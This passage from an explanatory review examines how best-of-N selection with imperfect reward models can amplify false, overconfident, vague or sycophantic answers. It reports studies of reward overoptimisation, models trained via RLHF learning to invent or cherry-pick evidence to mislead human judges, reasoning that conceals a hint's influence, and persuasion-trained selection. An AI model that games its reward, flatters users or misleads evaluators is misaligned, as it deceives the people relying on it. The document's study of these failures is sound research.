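A difference in the spread of errors can be enough to make answers worse as N grows. If the errors in the example stay normal but those on bad answers have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the reward model is still right on average about both good and bad answers, and it still ranks a good answer above a bad one 67% of the time. But its most extreme overestimates now fall on bad answers, so selection returns a good answer 58% of the time at N = 4, 40% at N = 16, 16% at N = 64 and 0.3% at N = 1,024.

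Gao and colleagues suspect a more systematic dependence. In their example, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the model learns to reward length. Strong selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They attribute most of the bend in their curves, the $\beta$ term, to such failures outside the range of the training data. Kwa and colleagues also think dependence explains the decline, since the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. Neither paper isolates the cause directly, and Kwa and colleagues allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the public ones.

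### Accuracy on typical answers and on rare ones

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what can be guaranteed without knowing the form of the error. They assume only that the reward model is accurate on average over the base model's own answers. Its mean squared error there is

$$\varepsilon^2=E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and $r^*$ the true reward.

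This average barely limits the error on rare answers. Selection can multiply an answer's probability by up to N, as the previous section showed. The mean squared error on selected answers can therefore be as large as $N\varepsilon^2$, and the typical error as large as $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. If a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and has $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit on its typical error is 0.08 at N = 64 but 0.9 at N = 8,192, which is nearly the whole scale.

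A reward model with that $\varepsilon$ could be slightly wrong about every answer, which would do little harm. It could also have a single blind spot, as the nearly perfect ranker in the previous section did, but a much rarer one, where one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores higher than all the others. Best-of-64 would then return a worthless answer only 0.6% of the time, but best-of-8,192 would return one 56% of the time. Ordinary test data would rarely contain such an answer.

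A small N has its own cost, because the candidates may not include a good answer. Huang and colleagues express this cost through coverage, which compares the base model with some better way of answering, $\pi^*$, that one would like to match:

$$C=E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ draws only from the best 1% of the base model's answers, each of those answers is 100 times as likely under $\pi^*$, and C is 100. A low C means good coverage: the base model already writes good answers fairly often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the average true reward of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most

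$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The term $C/N$ shrinks as the number of candidates increases, while $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ grows as selection reaches rarer answers. In some constructed cases the shortfall does grow with $\sqrt{N}$, so the danger is not an artefact of a loose proof.

Tuning N balances the two sources of error but does not achieve the best possible result. Even at the ideal N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while a more cautious selection rule that Huang and colleagues propose reduces it to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, leaving out constants. The gap closes if no single answer is much more likely under $\pi^*$ than under the base model. This condition is stricter than good average coverage, but it can hold when answers are simply right or wrong.

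Their experiments include GSM8K, a test of about 1,000 primary-school word problems with known answers. They tried four reward models, ranging from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the relative change in accuracy from the base model without selection to N = 8,192, with standard errors of about 1 to 2 points.

| Base model | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
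|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

As N grew, accuracy with OASST first rose above the base model's and then fell below it. By the covariance argument, errors independent of the answers could not have pushed accuracy below the base model's, however heavy their tail, so OASST's errors must have favoured some wrong answers. The other three reward models still improved accuracy with 8,192 candidates, so a large N is not harmful in itself. But Huang and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell where the harmful range begins, especially for an individual prompt.

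### Does tuned best-of-N fall short?

A year later, Adam Block, one of the same researchers, wrote a reply with Sriraman. They also sample from a base model and score the answers with an imperfect reward model, but they measure success and error differently. Success is the win rate against a fresh answer from the base model. The reward model's error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, is essentially how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers from the base model. Like best-of-N selection, this measure depends only on how the answers rank, whereas squared error changes with the scale of the scores.

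For coverage they use $\mathcal E_M$, the part of $\pi^*$'s probability that lies above M times the base model's. It is zero if $\pi^*$ never makes an answer more than M times as likely. Up to constants, they prove that the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})+\mathcal E_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}.$$

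They also prove that, when N is well tuned, no method using the same samples and scores can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The first part of the bound still grows with N, so sampling too many candidates is still risky.

The two results are compatible because one concerns expected reward and the other concerns win rate. The cases in which Huang and colleagues show best-of-N to be suboptimal depend on rare answers with unusually high true reward. Missing such an answer can lower expected reward a lot but win rate very little. An answer at the 99th percentile of true quality already beats 99% of the base model's answers, so replacing it with the best possible answer can raise the win rate by at most one percentage point.

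Win rate likewise hides how bad a losing answer is. Medical advice that gives a lethal dose and advice that misspells a drug name both count as a loss if the rival answer is better. Someone who cares how bad the answers are has reason to prefer expected reward, provided they can put meaningful numbers on the harm. Sriraman and Block show that either measure of the reward model's error can be tiny while the other is large, and that a small $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ gives no general guarantee about expected reward.

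The disagreement disappears for questions where an answer is simply right or wrong. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds exactly half a point to the win rate, so selection methods rank the same on both measures. Both papers conclude that best-of-N is close to optimal in this case if N is well chosen. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated rule, either in quality or in the number of samples needed.

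The guarantee for win rate is weak at the error rates of real reward models. If a reward model misorders 1% of pairs, the part of the bound that grows with N is 0.74 at N = 16, ignoring constants, while the largest possible shortfall in win rate is 1. The reward models that Razin and colleagues tested misordered at least 34% of the trained model's own pairs. When best-of-N works well with such reward models, their errors must be less harmful than the worst case the theorem allows.

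## Which false or misleading answers do reward models score highly?

If a reward model's errors favour one kind of wrong answer, best-of-N selection can be less accurate than the base model alone. Researchers look for such errors by testing reward models on answers they know to be true or false, or by varying one feature of an answer, such as its length or how confident it sounds, and checking whether the score changes.

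### Factual errors

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 contains 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues had several language models answer them, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to include subtle factual errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers in each test item. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They spot-checked the labels, but both models could still have labeled a shared misconception as accurate.

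Scores on this part of the benchmark go as low as 67.4%, even among the leading systems listed. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall average, scores 84.6%, so it ranks a false answer first on about 15% of the questions.

Reward models were least accurate when all the false answers were natural mistakes instead of planted ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that reward models are good at spotting planted errors, but don't investigate why. A likely reason is that a model instructed to write something false has to depart from its usual output, which can make the answer look odd. For example, one false answer in the benchmark refers to a "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket. A natural mistake is likely enough under a language model to appear without such an instruction, and a reward model built from a similar language model may treat it as just as plausible.

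Over half of the benchmark's factuality items use planted mistakes, because natural mistakes alone would have supplied too few items. The mistakes in best-of-N candidates are mostly natural, so the benchmark scores probably overstate how well reward models catch them.

### Confidence

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models: an older one based on the DeBERTa language model, and four newer ones, including the Skywork model above. They argue that a reward model capable of judging a question should rank answers to it in this order, shown here for the Great Wall question:

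1. Correct and direct: "The answer is no."
2. Correct but hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is no."
3. Incorrect but hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is yes."
4. Incorrect and direct: "The answer is yes."

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 2.4% of the time. The only exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and question set was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA.

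Hedging also hurt correct answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The Skywork reward model's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46%, meaning it scored the wrong answer above the correct one more often than not.

Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, because the reader learns less from a hedged answer. But the penalty should be smaller when the reward model cannot identify the right answer. On MMLU, it was hardly smaller for the Skywork model, which scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one for 99.7% of the questions it otherwise judged correctly and 98.6% of those it misjudged.

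The preference for directness may depend on who supplies the labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines pairs of answers about images, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. When the two answers were similar in length, expressions such as "likely" and "suggests" appeared 1.48 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. These hedges are also milder than "I'm not entirely sure", and they qualify a claim without explicitly mentioning the speaker's doubt.

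An answer can also mislead by leaving out how the model arrived at it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and collected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Some responses acknowledged the hint's influence, while others argued for the new answer without acknowledging it. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they prompted GPT-4o to act as one. It gave higher scores to the responses that didn't acknowledge the influence, for every model and hint tested. In their published example, both responses choose the same wrong option, but the one that acknowledges the hint's influence scores 0 and the other scores 9.

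### Length and vagueness

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where a solution can grow longer without becoming less correct. They compared a wrong solution of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. The older reward model did no better than chance on the short pairs but scored the padded correct solution above the wrong one 83.7% of the time, so it was rewarding length. All four newer models had the opposite bias. The Allen Institute's model scored the correct solution higher 81.2% of the time when the solution was short but only 56.2% when it was padded. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers.

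The five newer models sometimes favour shorter answers, but on RewardBench 2 they all tended to give longer answers higher scores. The longer answers there may also be better.

Existing long answers differ from short ones in many ways besides length, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length by comparing them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

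The four reward models tested disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more often than people did. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs for list formatting. Both reward models and people strongly favour lists, so these scores reflect a human preference.

A reward model that favours vague answers could raise factual accuracy while making the answers less informative, which complicates measuring truthfulness. The study pairs the specific claim that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" with the vague claim that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". The vague claim is true and almost impossible to get wrong. A reward model can favour such answers and still penalise hedging, because a vague answer can sound entirely confident.

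### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to each question. They counted only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer could not explain a failure. With the suggestion added, the reward models ranked the user's wrong answer first on 24% to 63% of these questions.

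The table shows their results on hedging, length and agreement. The hedging columns give averages over four question sets. The figures for direct answers were calculated by adding the reported penalty for hedging to the hedged figures.

| Reward model | Correct beats wrong, both direct | Correct but hedged beats wrong and direct | Correct beats wrong, both short | Correct but padded beats wrong and short | Switches to user's wrong answer |
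|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50% | 40% | 50% | 84% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 79% | 68% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 85% | 71% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 81% | 56% | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 75% | 68% | 31% |

For each question containing a user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the belief, then scored them all with public reward models. The reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. It was positive on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On most questions the reward models scored corrections higher on average, so selection need not always favour the false belief, as the next section explains.

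In the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. Chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, so the results concern flattery and deference more than false statements.

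### How labellers pass on their errors

Some of these biases are visible in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models appear to have amplified these modest preferences into strong ones. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

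A labeller may also share the user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing answers tend to favour those that match the user's views, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from this result. A labeller who believes the Great Wall myth could choose the flattering candidate 4 simply because it seems correct.

Other labellers have no opinion and lack the time to form one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried labellers may judge by superficial features, and that a forced choice hides their uncertainty. It recommends letting them answer "unsure" and having them rate accuracy separately from other qualities.

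In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model against a score learned from such judgements. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. People then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide whether the answer was right. After training with a general-purpose reward model, people approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story.

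Later work undermined this as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model never saw the story, and that the model in training saw only a short opening excerpt. In about 86–88% of cases, the excerpt contained too little information to answer the question. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and let it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the original experiments, and not the study with people.

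In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This is realistic for many labels, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained, which could then do little except try to persuade. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but dispute how much it does so in a normal set-up. Their rerun suggests that a reward model rewards convincing falsehoods much less when it can check answers against their source.

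### Not knowing and not caring

A reward model can score a false answer highly because it lacks the relevant fact, or because it has the fact but gives more weight to style. The hedging test helps separate these two causes. When both answers were direct, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the wrong one higher about 27% of the time, mostly because of missing knowledge or poor reasoning. Hedging the correct answer raised the error rate by another 27 percentage points. This increase comes from style, since the hedge didn't change which answer was right.

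The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves show both problems. When they trained Llama models of two sizes on the same comparisons, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% on factuality and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.3%, as one would expect if the larger model contained more knowledge. The choice of comparisons mattered even more. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% after training on one collection and 62.5% after training on another, although it started with the same knowledge both times. The better collection was also more than three times as large, so the contents of the comparisons may not explain the whole gap.

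If a reward model scores false answers highly because it lacks knowledge, it needs a stronger base model or access to sources. More comparisons from labellers who don't know the answer either would help little. If it favours a particular style, it needs training comparisons in which the answer with that style loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose slightly for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

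A bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to correct because the user's suggestion can be useful evidence. On multiple-choice mathematics questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had misjudged, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 96% of the time. On questions it had judged correctly, a wrong suggestion led it to a wrong answer 76% of the time. Training the model to ignore users' suggestions would prevent many of those errors, but it would also remove the benefit of correct suggestions.

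## When does a larger N make answers truer, and when less true?

Selection makes answers truer when the base model's highest-scoring answers are false less often than its answers overall, and less true when they are false more often. This follows from the earlier covariance identity, with the feature $g$ set to 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. A reward model can therefore have all the biases described in the previous section and still improve truthfulness, as long as few of the answers it ranks highest are false. Experiments have found both outcomes, sometimes with the same reward model.

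### Where selection has helped

One of the earliest results came from Nakano and colleagues, who tested their web-browsing system on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Their largest model had 175 billion parameters and returned the best of 64 answers. Its answers were true for 75% of the questions and both true and informative for 54%. This model and two smaller versions all scored higher on both measures than any of the GPT-3 models they were built from. Informativeness matters because the largest GPT-3 model, under one of the two prompts tried, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.

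It is unclear how much of the improvement came from selection. N rose with model size, from 4 to 16 to 64, and GPT-3 had no browser. People judged the browsing system's answers, while GPT-3's were scored with an automated metric. Nakano and colleagues also cut their system's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty, and an empty answer counts as truthful. They think the system did better because it favoured reliable sources, partly because the search engine filters its results and partly because they told labellers to value trustworthy references. Selection could have contributed, because the labellers' choices trained the reward model, but there is no TruthfulQA score for the same model without selection.

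Selection did not remove all of the system's mistakes. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, the best-of-64 system drew on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues found that the system usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. They also warned that judging answers by their references encourages a model to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing.

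In a later experiment, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) kept N and the base model fixed and changed only the score. The researchers drew 32 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o as base models. They selected once with ArmoRM, a preference-trained reward model, and once with ArmoRM plus automated correctness checks, including one for factual claims. Selection with the checks was clearly better, so selection with ArmoRM alone had missed correct answers among the 32.

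In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the reward model ArmoRM raised accuracy on school mathematics problems even with 8,192 candidates. But Peng and colleagues found that on pairs of answers to knowledge questions, it picked the correct answer only 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. On a set of chat questions, it chose the better answer in 76.7% of ordinary pairs but only 34.6% of hard ones. Testing ArmoRM on arithmetic would therefore have given a developer good reason to use a large N, but little reason to expect the same benefit on questions of fact.

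Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between tasks in their best-of-16 experiment. One task was PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure people and things. Reward models' performance on PopQA was less closely related than usual to their benchmark scores and their results on the other tasks. The researchers also had to use a fairly weak base model, because with stronger ones more of the 16 candidates were already correct and the choice of reward model made less difference.

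### Selecting with Claude 2's reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested directly whether selection makes answers more sycophantic. They used the reward model with which Anthropic had trained its chatbot Claude 2. For each prompt they drew 32 answers from a version of the older Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and then selected the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

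- **Feedback sycophancy:** the model is more positive about an argument when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- **Answer sycophancy:** the model's accuracy shifts when the user tentatively suggests an answer.
- **Mimicry sycophancy:** the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model repeats the error without correcting it.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N grew. Feedback sycophancy rose, according to a shorter post also titled *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The two kinds that fell involve checkable facts, so a larger N made answers truer on these tests. Feedback sycophancy concerns how generously the model judges someone's argument, and there is often no single correct verdict.

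The reward model's training data makes the mixed results less surprising. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons from that data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but people also tended to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Best-of-N selects the answer whose combination of features scores highest, which can be a truthful answer on one task and a flattering one on another.

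They then compared this reward model with a version that had the same parameters but a different prompt. Before each conversation, they inserted a user's request for truthful answers and a reply in which the assistant agreed. The answers selected with this prompt were consistently less sycophantic. Since the parameters hadn't changed, any knowledge that helped select those answers was already in the original model. Some of the sycophancy that remained under ordinary selection therefore came from how the reward model weighted that knowledge.

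Best-of-N selection reduced mimicry sycophancy, but both mimicry and feedback sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the two experiments used different starting models and prompts. In the identities for both methods, the direction of change depends on which answers the starting model writes.

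### When truthful answers are rare

Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that seldom answered truthfully: Claude 1.3, prompted to agree convincingly with each of 266 misconceptions. They drew 4,096 answers per misconception and selected among them with Claude 2's reward model, a truth-prompted version of it, or an "oracle" that always prefers a truthful answer. Averaged over the misconceptions, selecting with Claude 2's reward model made the answers more truthful. The truth-prompted version did somewhat better, and the oracle did much better.

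For the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated as most likely to be true, Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the oracle. The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 answers is truthful, so for about a quarter of these misconceptions no scorer could have selected a truthful one. For about another half, at least one answer was truthful, but the reward model ranked a false one above it. These percentages are rough because each of the eight difficulty levels contains only about 33 of the 266 misconceptions, if the levels are equal in size.

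Whether best-of-N selects a correction depends heavily on how the correction is written. Claude 2's reward model scored a polished sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic answer, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. In the Great Wall example, a larger N would probably make answers more sycophantic if the base model corrects people with a bare "No", but the same reward model could make answers more truthful if the base model explains the mistake.

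### The condition for amplifying false agreement

Shapira and colleagues express this dependence on the base model as an exact condition. On a prompt that contains a false belief, an answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it, so the earlier identity for a feature that an answer has or lacks applies. Selection increases agreement if and only if the weight $U^{N-1}$ is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, which means agreeing answers must be over-represented at the high reward quantiles that count most for that N. For N = 2, if a share $p$ of the base model's answers agree with the user, and a random agreeing answer outranks a random correcting one with probability $q$, selection changes the share by $2p(1-p)(q-\tfrac12)$. Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever $q$ is above one half.

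Shapira and colleagues trace the problem back to the human comparisons. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. They measure the labellers' bias on a prompt by the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B(x)=E_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)}\right].$$

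Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer from the base model and $y_0$ is a random correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores. With unlimited comparisons that fit this model, $B(x)$ therefore equals the reward tilt.

This statistic can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are plausible and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Labellers then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is −0.09, because the absurd answers' heavy losses outweigh the plausible answers' narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that a majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive tilt.

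The same example shows that the tilt can be a poor guide to best-of-N selection. The plausible agreeing answers all score 0.41 above the corrections, and because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, it doesn't matter how badly the absurd ones score. If half of the base model's answers agree with the user, best-of-2 raises the share to 70% and best-of-4 raises it to 91%, even though the tilt is negative. Shapira and colleagues derived the link between tilt and behaviour for reinforcement learning with weak optimisation pressure, where the size of the scores matters. Experiments are needed to find out whether the tilt also predicts the effect of selection.

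Real labellers will not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly either. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is at least

$$B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average gap between the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average gap of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, any $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a positive tilt. That is the value of $B$ if agreeing answers win every mixed pair with a probability of just under 56%, so a mild bias would be enough. With a worse fit the guarantee disappears, and they construct a case in which $B$ is 0.32 and the tilt is −0.07.

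They also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in it. If they are right, a chat service that learns from its own users' ratings would be more prone to this bias than one that hires independent labellers.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt on factual questions, many from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, with added pressure from the user, and found it positive on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. In one version, the user suggests an answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In another, the user disputes the model's first reply and asks, "Are you sure?" The tilt was positive slightly more often when the user disputed the reply. The researchers obtained the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by instructing a model either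 to support the user or to put accuracy first. The three reward models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than the others.

They then sorted the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N selection on a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. The theorem would have guaranteed this result if the researchers had measured the quantiles of the second model's own answers. Instead, they used a plain average over another model's answers, and it was enough to predict the direction, which makes the finding more useful. Cases like the one with the absurd answers, where tilt and selection go in opposite directions, were evidently not common enough to hide the trend.

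The figure of 30–40% is less certain. The instruction to support the user may also have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. All three reward models are small compared with commercial systems. Some prompts do not involve a false belief, such as a published example that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

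Because of these opposite trends, an average over all prompts can also hide harm. Suppose that the model agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time on every prompt, and that selection raises this rate to 60% on 35% of prompts and lowers it to 20% on the rest. The overall rate falls from 40% to 34%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that selection had reduced sycophancy, although it had made answers less truthful on 35% of prompts. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement meant to prevent such increases, which is discussed later with the other penalties.

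### How much sycophancy is there before selection?

Selection can only amplify sycophancy that the base model already produces, and base models often produce a lot of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

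One of the benchmarks bears directly on truthfulness because it measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. Preference training lowered this rate in two of the three models, from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3 and from 53.4% to 48.0% in SmolLM3, and raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues studied methods that train a model directly on comparisons, not best-of-N selection, but their results are evidence against the assumption that optimizing harder for human preferences always produces more flattery. The results also suggest that a developer who wants fewer sycophantic answers after selection should examine both the reward model and the example answers used to train the base model.

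### Why a test at small N can mislead

The effect can also change direction as N grows on a single prompt. Suppose a base model's answers fall into three bands by score. Answers in the bottom half are false 29% of the time, those in the next 49% are false 10% of the time, and those in the top 1% are false 60% of the time. The top band might mostly be answers like candidate 4 in the Great Wall example, which are detailed and warm but false.

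The best of N answers falls in the bottom half only if all N do, which has probability $0.5^N$. It falls below the top band with probability $0.99^N$. At N = 4 these probabilities are 0.0625 and 0.961, so the selected answer is false with probability

$$0.0625\times0.29+0.898\times0.10+0.039\times0.60\approx0.13.$$

The table shows where the selected answer comes from at different values of N, and how often it is false.

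| | Share false | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the bottom half | 29% | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| From the next 49% | 10% | 49% | 90% | 85% | 37% |
| From the top 1% | 60% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 63% |
| **Selected answer is false** | | **20%** | **13%** | **17%** | **42%** |

The first few candidates help because they nearly eliminate answers from the bottom half. After that, extra candidates mainly replace answers from the reliable middle band with answers from the unreliable top band. The error rate is lowest at N = 5. From N = 23 onward, it is higher than with no selection, and it approaches 60% as N grows.

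A developer who tried N = 4 on 200 such prompts would expect about 26 false answers, down from 40 without selection. Only about 8 of the 200 selected answers would come from the top band, so the developer would see no sign that raising N to 100 more than triples the error rate. An ordinary accuracy test would also give little sign of the problem, because only 3% of all false answers are in the top band. If the order within each band is random, a true answer outranks a false one 63% of the time, which is typical of the reward models that Razin and colleagues tested.

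A test at small N can also make selection at larger N look worse than it is. Shapira and colleagues give an example for the exponential rule of reinforcement learning that carries over to selection. Suppose half of a base model's answers agree with a false belief and score 1. The other half correct the belief and score 0, except for one in twenty of these corrections, which is excellent and scores 5. Best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 85% of the time, but best-of-64 does so only 20% of the time because the larger sample usually includes an excellent correction.

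In both examples, the behaviour at large N depends on a small group of top-scoring answers, which a developer can inspect. In the three-band case, a developer who drew 1,000 answers to one prompt and checked the ten highest-scoring would expect about six to be false.

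## What happens to accuracy when the score predicts persuasion?

A reward model trained on people's choices between answers gives persuasive answers higher scores only if people tended to choose them. A developer can also train a reward model to predict persuasion directly. In the largest experiment of this kind, selecting answers with such a model made open models more persuasive and their factual claims slightly less accurate. In commercial models, it increased persuasiveness less and had no clear effect on accuracy.

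### Training a reward model on changes of mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three studies for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), in which British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group. In the studies that tested selection, the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or office work. Persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

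To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first study. They cut each conversation off after one turn, two turns and so on, and trained the model to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person had given the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. The researchers then used the model for best-of-N selection at every turn, with N = 12 in the second study and N = 20 in the third.

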